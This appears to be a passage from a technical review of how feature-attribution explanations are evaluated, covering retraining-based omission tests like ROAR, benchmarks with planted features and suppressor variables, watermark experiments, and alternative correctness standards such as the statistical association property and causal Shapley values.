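A counterexample to ROAR uses two independent coin tosses, x1 and x2, and a target that equals x1. An attribution gives scores of (2, 1) if x1 is the important feature and (1, 2) if x2 is, and each happens half of the time. ROAR removes the higher-scoring feature and trains a new model. If x1 is removed, the new model can only guess, but if x2 is removed, it still has x1, so the best possible accuracy is 75% on average. A modified attribution gives x1 the sum of the two original scores and x2 that sum minus a small amount. The sum is always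 3, so the new scores are the same in every case and contain no information about which feature was important. But ROAR now always removes x1, and accuracy falls to 50%. ROAR therefore rates the modified attribution as better because it no longer depends on the model.

The proof shows only that this can happen. The processing rule happened to favour the feature that predicts the target, and a rule that favoured x2 would have made the score worse. To test whether it happens with ordinary processing, Song and colleagues blurred real attributions on three image collections. They compared nine attributions and baselines at three removal rates, for a total of 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. Replacing each attribution value with the highest one nearby, which also produces more solid masks, improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score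 in 76. Many of the individual differences were small, and the results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose attributions are already coarse.

They also measured how patchy each mask was by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For unprocessed attributions, a straight-line fit using patchiness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the collection and removal rate.

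A defender of ROAR could object that blurring may make an attribution more accurate even though it adds no information. The average of ten thermometer readings contains no more information than the readings themselves, but it is a better estimate of the temperature than most of them. If pixel scores are noisy, averaging each one with its neighbours could likewise improve the ranking. This could explain the 76 improvements, but not the result for the random rectangle, which has no ranking to improve. That result shows that the shape of a mask alone can change the score a great deal, but not how much of the benefit of blurring comes from shape.

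### What defenders of retraining can still claim

Hooker and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they were testing the wrong model. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, the inputs were either useless to the model or redundant.

The claim about drops is defensible in a slightly different form. If the original network is 77% accurate and no network could do better than 42% on what remains, the original must have used some of the removed pixels, since otherwise it would also have been limited to 42%. This argument requires the new network to come close to the best possible accuracy. Nobody can verify that directly, but repeated training gives some assurance. The argument also gives the right result for the bank's old model, which was 69% accurate. Neither removal took a new model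 below 69%, so neither result shows that the old model used the removed feature.

This conclusion, however, applies only to the removed pixels as a group, not to their order. On ImageNet, accuracy was 42% after removing the half of the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared with gradients, and 69% after removing a random half. Both are below the 77% reached with no pixels removed, so by this argument the original network used something in both halves. To conclude that SmoothGrad-Squared ranks pixels more correctly than a random ordering, one has to compare the sizes of the two drops, which also depend on redundancy, the shape of the masks and what the masks reveal about the class.

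Cai and colleagues try to keep the benefits of retraining while changing the original model less. They keep the top-ranked pixels, freeze all the network's layers except the last, and train only that layer on a tenth of the altered training images. The frozen layers still process the pixels as the original network did, so a feature that the network never learned to detect is less likely to raise accuracy. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining. With 10% of the pixels kept, accuracy on handwritten digits was 96% when Integrated Gradients ranked the pixels and 33% when they were chosen at random. On two collections of photographs, accuracy was 32% and 36% with Integrated Gradients, compared with 19% and 15% with random pixels.

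Cai and colleagues expected that Integrated Gradients should come first, and these results fit that expectation. But they also treat the expectation as evidence that the test works, so the results cannot independently support the attribution. When Integrated Gradients did no better than random on ImageNet with Swin-T, they attributed this to a fault in the method. Keeping pixels does not prevent leaks either. Rong and colleagues point out that the masks from an attribution could cover the top of the image in one class and the bottom in the other, and a retrained network would then score perfectly from the masks alone.

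Song and colleagues advise against ranking attributions by ROAR or ROAD scores alone, but they do not want researchers to abandon these tests. They recommend reporting the patchiness of the masks alongside the scores. Comparing each attribution with random masks of similar patchiness would be a stricter check, since a solid mask would then gain less from its shape. Even if an attribution beat the random masks, this would only show that it found pixels whose information a new network could not replace. The original network might have based its decisions on other pixels.

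## Tests with planted features

Ordinary networks have no known correct attribution to test against, but an experimenter can create one by planting a feature, which means building data in which chosen pixels or words carry all the information about the class. A correct attribution should then highlight the planted feature, and a good omission test should rank that attribution above one that highlights something else.

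### Did the model learn the planted feature?

Researchers who plant a feature know that it is informative, but not whether the model uses it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of a network that distinguishes squares from circles. It might recognise a square by its whole outline, by straight lines or only by its corners, and all three strategies could be perfectly accurate. They also trained a network on pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the class. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures by using the objects at the edge and ignoring those in the centre. An attribution that left out the centre would be correct for this network, but it would score worse when compared with the planted features.

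High accuracy is therefore a necessary but weak check. If the planted feature is the only source of information, an accurate model must use some of it, but perhaps not all. A stronger check is to change the feature in the test data and see whether the predictions change. This is also an omission test, but the experimenter has each picture from before the feature was added, so they don't need to invent something to put in its place. Experimenters can also grade attributions leniently, penalising credit for the background more than missing credit for planted pixels. Zhang and colleagues went furthest by setting the network's weights by hand, so that they knew what it computed.

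These designs differ in the kind of answer they supply. Data with a planted feature show which features are informative, while hand-set weights show which inputs the output depends on. A suppressor therefore counts as a wrong answer when the test is based on planted features, but as a right answer when it is based on hand-set weights.

### A linear benchmark with a suppressor

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built images of 8 × 8 pixels by adding three layers:

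x = λ1·a·y + λ2·d·ρ + λ3·η

The class y is 1 or −1. The signal pattern a has one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The distractor pattern d has one blob in the upper left and one in the upper right, and its strength ρ is a random number unrelated to the class. The last layer, η, is noise correlated between pixels. The three weights add up to 1. Wilming and colleagues tried five values of the signal weight λ1 from 0 to 0.08 and split the remaining weight equally between the distractor and the noise.

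The upper right blob is a suppressor, which a classifier can use to subtract the distractor from the upper left blob. The lower left blob contains signal but no distractor.

For each value of λ1, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each and tested them on the other 200. Accuracy on new images rose from chance with no signal to nearly perfect at the strongest signal, so the classifiers had learned to extract the planted information.

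They then tested whether each attribution ranked the signal pixels above the rest, using two measures. The first was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen other pixel. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second was the share of signal pixels among those scoring above a threshold, set so that at least 90% of the non-signal pixels fall below it. Suppose an image has 14 signal pixels and 50 others. If 10 signal pixels and 5 of the others exceed the threshold, the score is 10/15, or 67%. This measure is more lenient than AUROC towards attributions that leave out signal pixels the classifier didn't need.

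Two of the methods, permutation importance and Fisher and colleagues' model reliance, apply the omission-based definition directly. The first measures the rise in the error rate, and the second measures the change in the loss. The median AUROC levelled off at around 0.6 for both methods and for LIME. Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Four methods approached a perfect score at the strongest signal. The simplest of them, Pattern, scores each pixel by its covariance with the classifier's output.

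In an example map, both permutation-based methods gave the lower left corner, which has only signal, much less importance than the upper right corner, which has no signal. Someone who used such a map to find the signal would look in the wrong place.

Permutation's AUROC was low partly because it gave most pixels very little importance, and a map with a few high scores cannot rank all the signal pixels above the background. The threshold measure is less sensitive to this problem. It showed a smaller gap between permutation and the other methods, but the order of the methods was similar.

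Pattern's win is also less impressive than it looks, because Wilming and colleagues define a correct answer as the pixels associated with the class, and Pattern measures each pixel's association with the output of a classifier that almost always gets the class right. Pattern therefore measures nearly the same thing that the benchmark scores, as occlusion does in a test that removes one word at a time. The benchmark shows that permutation importance differs greatly from informativeness. It doesn't show that permutation importance misdescribes the classifier, which does need the upper right corner.

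### Shapes that a linear model cannot recognise

The linear benchmark does not show whether the problem also affects neural networks. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) planted T-shaped and L-shaped figures, each made of four square blocks, in 64 × 64 pixel images. The background was independent noise, blurred noise or a photograph. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels beside a shape contain information about the noise mixed into the shape and can act as suppressors.

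There were four tasks:

- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape changes the contrast of the background and is not simply added to it.
- In the moving task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the exclusive-or task, every image contains both shapes, each either added or subtracted. The class depends on whether the two have the same sign.

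Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. They trained a linear model on the linear task, and a fully connected and a convolutional network on all four tasks, choosing signal strengths at which average accuracy reached at least 80%. In the final runs, average accuracy was between 85.8% and 100%. They scored sixteen attribution methods, including permutation importance, on images that the classifiers got right. They also scored four baselines that do not use the classifier: two edge-detection filters, random numbers and the image itself.

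One measure is the share of total importance that falls on the planted shapes. In the linear task both positions count, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. The two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before their edges are smoothed, so a map that spreads importance evenly would score about 0.13. In the moving task the shape is thinner and covers about 64 pixels, so the same map would score less than 0.02. A second measure is the work it would take to move the importance onto the shapes if it were a pile of earth. It penalises importance far from a shape more than importance just outside its edge.

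No method scored best in every test. Scores were usually lower on blurred noise than on independent noise, as expected if the methods assign importance to suppressors. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend Pattern to neural networks, did well on the linear task but less well on most of the others.

The worst result for attribution methods came from the moving task with blurred noise. When Clark and colleagues explained the fully connected network, a Laplace filter, which marks edges, scored better on the earth-moving measure than every attribution method, including permutation importance. The filter has no access to the network, so its success suggests that the shapes stood out clearly enough to be found without explaining anything. Clark and colleagues advise caution about this task for that reason.

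The convolutional network's attributions also scored much better than the fully connected network's, although the two networks were almost equally accurate on the same images (100% and 99.5%). The attribution methods may have failed on one network, or the networks may have used different pixels. Accuracy alone cannot show which happened, so Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand.

In the exclusive-or task, no single pixel of the planted shapes is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as important because the class depends on them by construction. This is sensible, but the benchmark's known answer is then no longer just the set of features associated with the target.

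### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In a 2026 study, Clark and colleagues planted watermarks in real photographs, 4,800 of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained one group of networks with class-dependent watermarks, which were mostly on dogs, a second with balanced watermarks, and a third on the same photographs without watermarks. Each group had 25 networks, trained from five random starts on each of five divisions of the data.

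They then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values), two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution (a variant of the gradient). For each picture, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels. A ratio of 2 means the watermark's pixels got, on average, twice as much importance as the picture's pixels overall.

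If attributions reflect what a network has learned about the classes, this ratio should be much higher in the first setting, where the watermark is evidence for a dog. But it was about 2 for pictures with the watermark and about 1 for pictures without it, whichever setting the network came from. Clark and colleagues used R² to measure the share of the variation in the ratio that each factor accounts for.

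| Factor | Networks compared | R² over the five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark present in the test picture | All three settings | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Watermark present in the test picture | Class-dependent and balanced | 0.61 to 0.70 |
| Watermark class-dependent in training | Class-dependent and balanced | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The ratio was reliably higher for the networks trained on class-dependent watermarks, but the difference was far too small to notice in an individual picture. For comparison, the presence of the watermark accounted for 39% of the variation when an edge filter replaced the attribution, and 51% when the brightness of the picture itself replaced it.

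They also reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation gave the bright watermark less importance than before, and Integrated Gradients mostly did too. Integrated Gradients can do this because it multiplies a sensitivity by the difference between a pixel and its reference value, which was zero here, so a pixel close to zero can get little importance whatever the network does with it.

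Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, drives these attributions more than anything the network has learned. But one of their results suggests that some of the attributions may be right about what the output depends on. Watermarks received the most importance in networks trained without them. These networks' AUROC for ranking dogs above cats was 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.87 when half of the pictures had a watermark, so the watermark did affect their output. Highlighting it would still badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether the network had learned to treat watermarks as a sign of dogs.

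Clark and colleagues tested attributions and did not calculate deletion curves, comprehensiveness or any other omission metric, so the R² values are not evidence that such metrics fail.

### Removing the watermark

The same study contains something close to an omission test, because Clark and colleagues ran every network on test pictures from all three settings. The table gives the AUROC.

| Watermarks in training | Class-dependent watermarks in test | Balanced watermarks in test | No watermarks in test |
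|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Removing the watermarks lowers the AUROC of the first group of networks from 0.92 to 0.86 but does not make the second group worse. A clean removal therefore distinguishes networks that use the watermark as evidence from networks that don't, which the five attribution methods barely did.

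The middle column works like shuffling, because half of all pictures still have a watermark, as in the class-dependent set, but the watermark is no longer related to the class. This lowers the first group's AUROC by 0.13, compared with 0.06 for removal. The drop is larger because randomly assigned watermarks give these networks false information about many of the animals, while removal only takes information away.

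Removing the watermark also avoids problems that ordinary omission tests cannot. Suppose the watermark is a suppressor for the second group of networks. Greying out some of the watermarked pixels would leave these networks with less information to correct for the rest of the watermark, and would also hide part of the animal. Taking the watermark off the photograph removes both the disturbance and the need to correct for it, so performance stays the same. Clark and colleagues could do this only because they had the original photographs.

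The comparison is confounded because removing the watermarks also changes the test distribution. Without watermarks, every dog looks like the 20% of dogs that had none in the class-dependent training set, and some of the drop could come from the networks trained on that set having seen few such dogs. Unfamiliarity with clean pictures in general is a poor explanation, because half of the training pictures were clean in both groups. A general lean towards "cat" is also unlikely to be the cause, because lowering every picture's dog score by the same amount would not change the AUROC. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.06 drop came from losing the clue and how much came from the changed mix of pictures.

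A second experiment gave a similar result with a feature that covers the whole image. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks' AUROC was 0.97 on similar pictures, 0.87 when all pictures had normal brightness and 0.64 when dark and bright pictures were equally common in both classes. Networks trained on pictures balanced in this last way scored 0.89 to 0.90 on all three sets. Four of the five attribution methods mostly followed the brightness of the test picture. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in altered pictures only when the alteration had been a clue to the class.

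### Do omission scores agree with known answers?

Few studies have scored the same attributions both by an omission test and against a known answer. Walker and Ewetz did so on a small scale with arithmetic problems, and their two checks gave conflicting results about the underlying methods. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network.

Their network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it has to name the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. The first layers detect the exact values of each colour, and later layers count the pixels. Every patch pixel changes a count by one, so all patch pixels matter equally, and background pixels don't matter. Pixels of the winning colour are evidence for the answer, and the other patch pixels are evidence against it.

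Zhang and colleagues also built a version that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs. It has extra detectors that respond to any colour outside the dataset and feed into the counts through random connections. This imitates a trained network's response to a grey patch without changing the correct attribution for the original images.

They ranked attribution methods by how well they found the pixels that matter for the answer, and compared this ranking with the rankings from three omission metrics: insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of those pixels' attribution scores. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the metric put the methods in the correct order.

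| Metric | Network disturbed by unfamiliar colours | Network that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

When unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, the insertion ranking had almost no relation to the correct one. Deletion and Sensitivity-N were informative but far from reliable. All three tests improved once these colours no longer disturbed the network, which supports the criticism that omission tests partly measure a network's response to strange inputs. Different data or a different task cannot explain the improvement, because only the response to unfamiliar colours had changed.

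Insertion did not rise above 0.42 even with the well-behaved network. One reason may be that the network converts its counts into probabilities. Suppose there are two colours and the picture has 30 red pixels and 20 blue ones. Starting from the plain background, restoring five red pixels gives counts of 5 and 0 and a probability for red of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%, which puts the insertion curve almost at its maximum. An attribution that ranks five red pixels first therefore gains little on insertion from ranking the other 25 correctly, although all 30 count when it is compared with the known answer.

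These correlations warrant some caution. Zhang and colleagues tested seven kinds of attribution method, a few of them in several versions, so each correlation is based on a short ranking. Their network is also unusual because it gives every relevant pixel the same weight.

They found that occlusion depended on the replacement colour in the same way. It passed their test when it covered pixels with the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when it used black. The two colours would look almost the same to a person. With a real photograph, nobody knows which colour, if any, represents the absence of a feature.

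Omission scores have also been misleading for graph neural networks, which process nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) starts with the links known to explain a classification and deletes more and more of them from the explanation. A score based on removing the explanation from the graph should fall steadily as this happens, but on one dataset it rose at first and was highest when half of the correct links were missing from the explanation. The paper's revised score closely followed the explanation's true quality, so the failure came from how the original test removed links.

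In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models on data with no feature to learn, using strings of 20 random tokens with random labels. They then looked at which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. Over many strings, an unbiased method should rank each position first about equally often. The plain gradient was the most biased towards particular positions in most cases, and sometimes strongly preferred the start of the text.

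Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not show which explanation method was best. In the dataset where Kamp and colleagues reported them, comprehensiveness was between 0 and 0.01 for every method, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0. The models' outputs hardly depended on the text, so removing any part of it made little difference. Under the usual interpretation, however, the comprehensiveness scores would mean that all the explanations were very bad, and the sufficiency scores would mean that they were all very good. Kamp and colleagues suggest using the two scores to check the model rather than the explanations, since values near zero correctly indicated that the model had found no pattern to exploit.

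More comparisons with known answers would be useful because omission metrics also give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing measures of faithfulness, including comprehensiveness, can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. If one explanation is known to be better, at least one of those measures must have ranked them incorrectly.

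### Do planted features resemble real ones?

These results may not apply to a network trained on ordinary data. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) discusses an experiment by Bastings and colleagues, who planted artificial clues in real texts and checked whether attributions found them. The paper considers this test more valid than the other approaches it reviews, but objects that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted clue than on texts without one, so the test shows only whether an attribution can find clues of that kind.

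*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds that Bastings and colleagues themselves found that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. A good result on planted data is therefore weak evidence that an explanation method will be faithful on the model and dataset someone cares about. The differences between equally accurate networks in XAI-TRIS also support this conclusion.

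The objection weakens good results more than bad ones. Most attribution methods are claimed to work for any network of a certain type, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a single network on which a method fails is enough to refute such a claim. Haufe and colleagues concede that planted data can only partially validate a method, because no benchmark covers every real situation, but they value it for producing counterexamples. The same applies to omission metrics. The result of 0.02 for insertion shows that the metric can fail completely, but not how often it does so on photographs.

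A counterexample matters more in practice the more closely it resembles real use. Zhang and colleagues admit that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they did not study transformers. Researchers have made more realistic tests by adding artificial lesions to real brain scans, but the lesions themselves may still be unrealistic. Clark and colleagues warn that lesions that stand out visually may make attribution methods that highlight anything conspicuous look better than they are, and they call for planted features that blend in.

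Wilming and colleagues recommend that people who use attributions run simulations with realistic data from their own field. For example, the hospital with the skin-cancer detector could add surgical ink to some of its images, more often to the cancerous ones, and train a copy of the detector on them. The hospital would know what an attribution or an omission test ought to find, and could check the answer using the same images without the ink. The result would still apply only to the copy and to deliberately added ink.

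## Other standards of correctness

Planted features provide a known correct attribution only for the dataset that contains them. A definition of correct attribution would apply to any model and any data, and researchers have proposed several alternatives to the definition based on omission.

### The statistical association property

The statistical association property is a requirement for attribution methods. Haufe and colleagues state it as an implication:

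if the method gives feature j a nonzero score, then feature j is statistically associated with the target

A feature is associated with the target if learning only that feature's value changes the probabilities of the target's values. A score counts as nonzero only if it is statistically significant.

A method violates the property if it assigns importance to a suppressor, but not if it gives an informative feature a score of zero. A method that gives every feature a score of zero therefore has the property, and so does one that reports each feature's correlation with the target without using the model. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

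Wilming and colleagues introduced it because they think people who hear that a feature is important usually assume the feature has a real connection to the target. If an explanation of a model that predicts a disease highlights a brain region, readers will take the region for a sign or cause of the disease. If a model uses a patient's sex only to correct another measurement, a clinician who sees that sex is important may conclude that it affects the risk of disease. A clinician who knows that sex does not affect the risk may reject a good model.

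Wilming and colleagues chose a definition based on association partly because researchers can test for association using data alone, and can build datasets in which they know the answer. They concede that a definition based on how the data arise would be more fundamental, but say it would be much harder to apply.

### Pattern in the two-feature model

Pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in their paper on the weights of linear models in brain research, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise and fall together, and zero if they are independent. In the two-feature model, x1 = y + η1 and x2 = η2, and the best weights are w1 = α and w2 = −α·c·s1/s2. The score of the suppressor is

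Cov(x2, output) = w1·Cov(x2, x1) + w2·Var(x2) = α·c·s1·s2 − α·c·s1·s2 = 0

The first term comes from the disturbance that x1 brings into the output, and the second from the model's correction for it. They cancel exactly. The score of the informative feature is

Cov(x1, output) = α(1 + s1²) − α·c²·s1² = α[1 + s1²(1 − c²)]

Wilming and colleagues print this second formula without the 1, which comes from the variance of y, but x2 still scores 0. With the earlier values of c = 0.8, s1² = 0.8 and s2² = 0.5, Pattern gives x1 a score of 0.91 and x2 a score of 0, whereas pixel flipping gave them 1.02 and 0.25.

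Pattern's score of zero for x2 depends on how good the model is. In the simplest case, where x1 = y + d and x2 = d, suppose a poorly trained model calculates x1 − 0.5·x2. Its output is y + 0.5·d, which has a covariance of 0.5 with x2. Pattern now gives x2 a nonzero score, although x2 is still uninformative about y, because Pattern measures association with the output and the property concerns association with the target. For the faulty model whose output always equals a coin toss, Pattern assigns all the importance to the coin. That violates the property, but a developer looking for the fault would want to know it. Haufe and colleagues say that Pattern and its extensions have the property under well-defined conditions, one of which is that the model predicts well.

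### Non-linear extensions

Covariance can miss relationships that are not straight lines. A patient's risk of death may rise when body temperature is either too low or too high, and the covariance between temperature and risk can then be zero. Clark and colleagues extended Pattern to additive models, which already contain a curve for each feature. Their method, PatternGAM, passes the feature through its curve first:

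score of feature i = Cov(f_i(x_i), g)/Var(g)

Here f_i is the curve for feature i, and g is the model's total before conversion to a probability. These scores are hard to compare because the curves can have any scale. The researchers therefore also predict the target from each curve separately and use the result to rescale that curve. The rescaled curve is flat if the feature is unrelated to the target.

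Clark and colleagues applied this to hospital records and compared the original curves with the rescaled ones. Some features predicted death on their own but had little effect in the full model. Others were ordinary suppressors. A third group predicted death weakly, but the model used them in the opposite direction, so someone reading the original curves would have got the direction of the association wrong.

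Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted Pattern to explain single predictions of any model. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model that imitates the original near the input, as LIME does. It then calculates each feature's covariance with the linear model's output over real training examples, giving more weight to those near the input. They use this output rather than the true label because covariance with the label would explain the task instead of the model.

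They illustrate it with independent hidden variables s1, s2 and d, and three features:

x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

The target y is 1 if s1 and s2 have the same sign and −1 otherwise. The best model predicts the sign of (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2. The third feature, x3, is a suppressor. For an input with s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, the linear approximation has weights in the proportion 1 : 2 : 1, so a gradient gives x3 as much credit as x1. If the hidden variables all have a variance of 1, the features' covariances with the approximation's output are in the proportion 1 : 2 : 0, so using covariances gives x3 no credit.

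This calculation uses the covariances of the whole population, although Gjølbye and colleagues present the result for any round neighbourhood of the input. In a very small neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated, and the scores return to those of the gradient. The user must therefore choose a neighbourhood small enough for the linear imitation to be accurate but large enough to show how the features are related.

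On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods on the exclusive-or and moving-shape tasks, except that edge filters did as well or better on moving shapes in blurred noise. These results may be optimistic because Gjølbye and colleagues chose every method's settings by comparing its attributions with the known answers on a separate set of images, and users with real data don't have such answers. PatternLocal also needs training images that line up with each other, like brain scans but unlike ordinary photographs.

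### Features that matter only in combination

In the example with three features, x1 and x2 are each independent of y. PatternLocal assigns importance to both, so it lacks the statistical association property here, although few people would call its answer wrong. The same problem arises with exclusive-or, where each feature alone is independent of the target but the two together determine it.

Under the property, both exclusive-or features must receive a score of zero. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) instead sets the correct score at 0.5 for each, because a model needs both. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) points out that the problem comes from the function itself and occurs even when the features are independent.

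Supporters of the property accept this difficulty. Martin and Haufe write that association with single features is generally not enough to assess relevance. Wilming and colleagues expected trouble with photographs in which objects of every class appear in the same place, because the information may then be only in how the pixels relate to each other.

The concession matters because Haufe and colleagues argue that every common purpose of explanations, including scientific discovery, requires the property. One example they give of what researchers hope to discover this way is a disease that depends on a complex interaction of unknown genes. If two independent mutations, each present in half of people, cause a disease only when a person has exactly one of them, neither is associated with the disease, so a method with the property would have to score both genes zero.

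Testing groups of features for association would let the two genes pass as a pair, but it would also readmit features that the property was meant to exclude. Any pair with one informative member would pass, such as blood glucose and a coin toss. Requiring a group to predict better than any of its members excludes the coin toss but not suppressors. For example, x1 = y + d predicts y with 84% accuracy, and adding the suppressor x2 = d makes the prediction perfect.

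*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) splits each feature's score into a standalone part, a part due to interactions and a part due to dependence between features, and proves that this decomposition is unique. Under it, the whole score of an exclusive-or feature comes from interaction. The decomposition is more informative than a single number, but it still describes only the statistics of the data, which may not be enough.

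For example, suppose two genes, x1 and x2, each have the value 1 or −1 and determine a disease y = x1·x2. In another study, an instrument measures the disease but reverses the sign of its reading at random. The reading is x1 = y·d, and x2 = d records whether a reversal occurred. Since d is 1 or −1, y = x1·x2 here as well. If the two genes in the first study, and y and d in the second, are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, the two datasets have the same distribution. Yet x2 is a cause of the disease in the first study and a record of a technical fault in the second, so no statistical measure can give it the right score in both.

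Martin and Haufe's solution is to add causal knowledge. Their version of Shapley values, cc-Shapley, supposes that someone has set the other features S from outside instead of just observing them, which they write as do(S):

gain from feature j = E[Y | x_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

They then average the gains with the usual Shapley weights. In the gene study, x1 and x2 each get ½·y. In the instrument study, x1 still gets ½·y, but x2 gets zero. If someone sets the reading by hand, it no longer contains any information about the disease, so x2 has nothing to correct. In the earlier diabetes example, breakfast gets zero for the same reason.

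The scores in the instrument study add up to only half of the prediction, so cc-Shapley lacks a property of Shapley values that many users like. A greater drawback is that the user has to know which variables cause which, and this generally cannot be learned from data alone. The scores also describe the best possible prediction of Y, not the behaviour of a particular model.

### Ignored features and traces of signal

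A model may ignore a feature associated with the target, as the bank model, which uses only debt, ignores income. The property allows a high score for income, which would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model works. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that models may not use every associated feature, and suggest keeping only features that pass a test of association and that a model-based method also identifies as important.

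| Model | Associated with the target | Output depends on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2, with x2 a suppressor | x1 | x1, x2 | x1 |
| Uses debt and ignores income | debt, income | debt | debt |
| Output always equals a coin toss | x1 | coin | none |
| Exclusive-or | none | x1, x2 | none |

The combination works in the first two rows. In the last two, it produces the same empty list for both models, although one performs at chance and the other is always right.

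A suppressor can also carry a little of the signal. For example, let x2 = 0.01·y + d. Alone, x2 now predicts y with 50.4% accuracy. The model's output, x1 − x2, is 0.99·y, so the model is still always right, and setting x2 to zero still lowers its accuracy to 84%. But this small change associates x2 with the target, so the property now permits any score for it. In practice, the verdict would depend on the amount of data, because a statistical test would usually fail to detect this association in 1,000 cases but detect it in a million.

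Wilming and colleagues do not specify the correct score in such cases, but reporting the strength of the association at least avoids the sudden change. Pattern gives x2 a hundredth of the score of x1, which fairly reflects how strongly each is associated with y.

### Correctness relative to a purpose

These hard cases are partly disputes about what the reader wants to know, which Haufe and colleagues propose to settle first. Developers of explanation methods would find out what their users need, for example through interviews, and turn each need into a formal problem. They would then design a method for that problem and check it by proof and on data with known answers. "Explanation" would become a general term, and each problem would have its own kind of correctness.

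Haufe and colleagues mention a regulator who asks whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model. That question can mean several things. Suppose a firm predicts applicants' job performance, in points, from a written test, whether they belong to a certain group, and whether they have taken a training course. Half of the applicants belong to the group and, independently, half have taken the course.

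As in the earlier hiring example, group membership is unrelated to ability but lowers test scores by 10 points. Applicants without the course have an average ability of 50. Those with it were 6 points abler to begin with, and the course adds another 2 points to their job performance without affecting the test. Among applicants with the same entries, half of the variance in test scores is noise. The best prediction is then

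performance = 25 + 0.5 × test + 5 × group + 5 × course

Because the test is noisy, it has a weight of only 0.5, so correcting a 10-point unfairness takes 5 points. The 5 points for the course are its 2-point benefit plus half of the 6-point difference in ability, which the test only partly reveals.

| Question | Group | Course |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the prediction change if only this entry changes? | 5 | 5 |
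| How much better do people with this attribute perform on average? | 0 | 8 |
| How much would changing the attribute in the world change performance? | 0 | 2 |

The first row is right for a developer who wants to know what the model does with its inputs. It doesn't show whether the model treats the group as a sign of good performance or corrects for an unfair test, so a regulator who wants to know that needs the second row. An applicant deciding whether to pay for the course needs the third, because taking the course would raise their predicted performance by 5 points but their real performance by only 2.

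An omission test cannot distinguish the two entries, because replacing either one with its average raises the model's mean squared error by 5² × 0.25 = 6.25. The 0.25 is the variance of an entry that is "yes" for half of the applicants.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives such questions a common form by defining different senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the output. It is marginally irrelevant if it is independent of the target, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the target once the other features are known. It is irrelevant to risk if the best available model predicts equally well without it, and causally irrelevant if setting it to different values does not change the distribution of the target. In the hiring example, group membership is irrelevant in the marginal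 and causal senses and relevant in the other three.

Raskutti and colleagues describe fairness rules in the same way. Demographic parity, for example, requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. The hiring model satisfies it because the correction cancels the effect of the group's lower test scores, even though changing only the group entry changes the prediction. The researchers also advise against benchmarking methods together unless they target the same kind of irrelevance.

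Even a formal definition may not match what the reader has in mind. Raskutti and colleagues' definition makes each gene in the exclusive-or example causally irrelevant, because setting it to either value leaves half the population with the disease. But changing that gene would change every individual's outcome. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a formalisation captures what users wanted, and they recommend seeking agreement among people from different disciplines.

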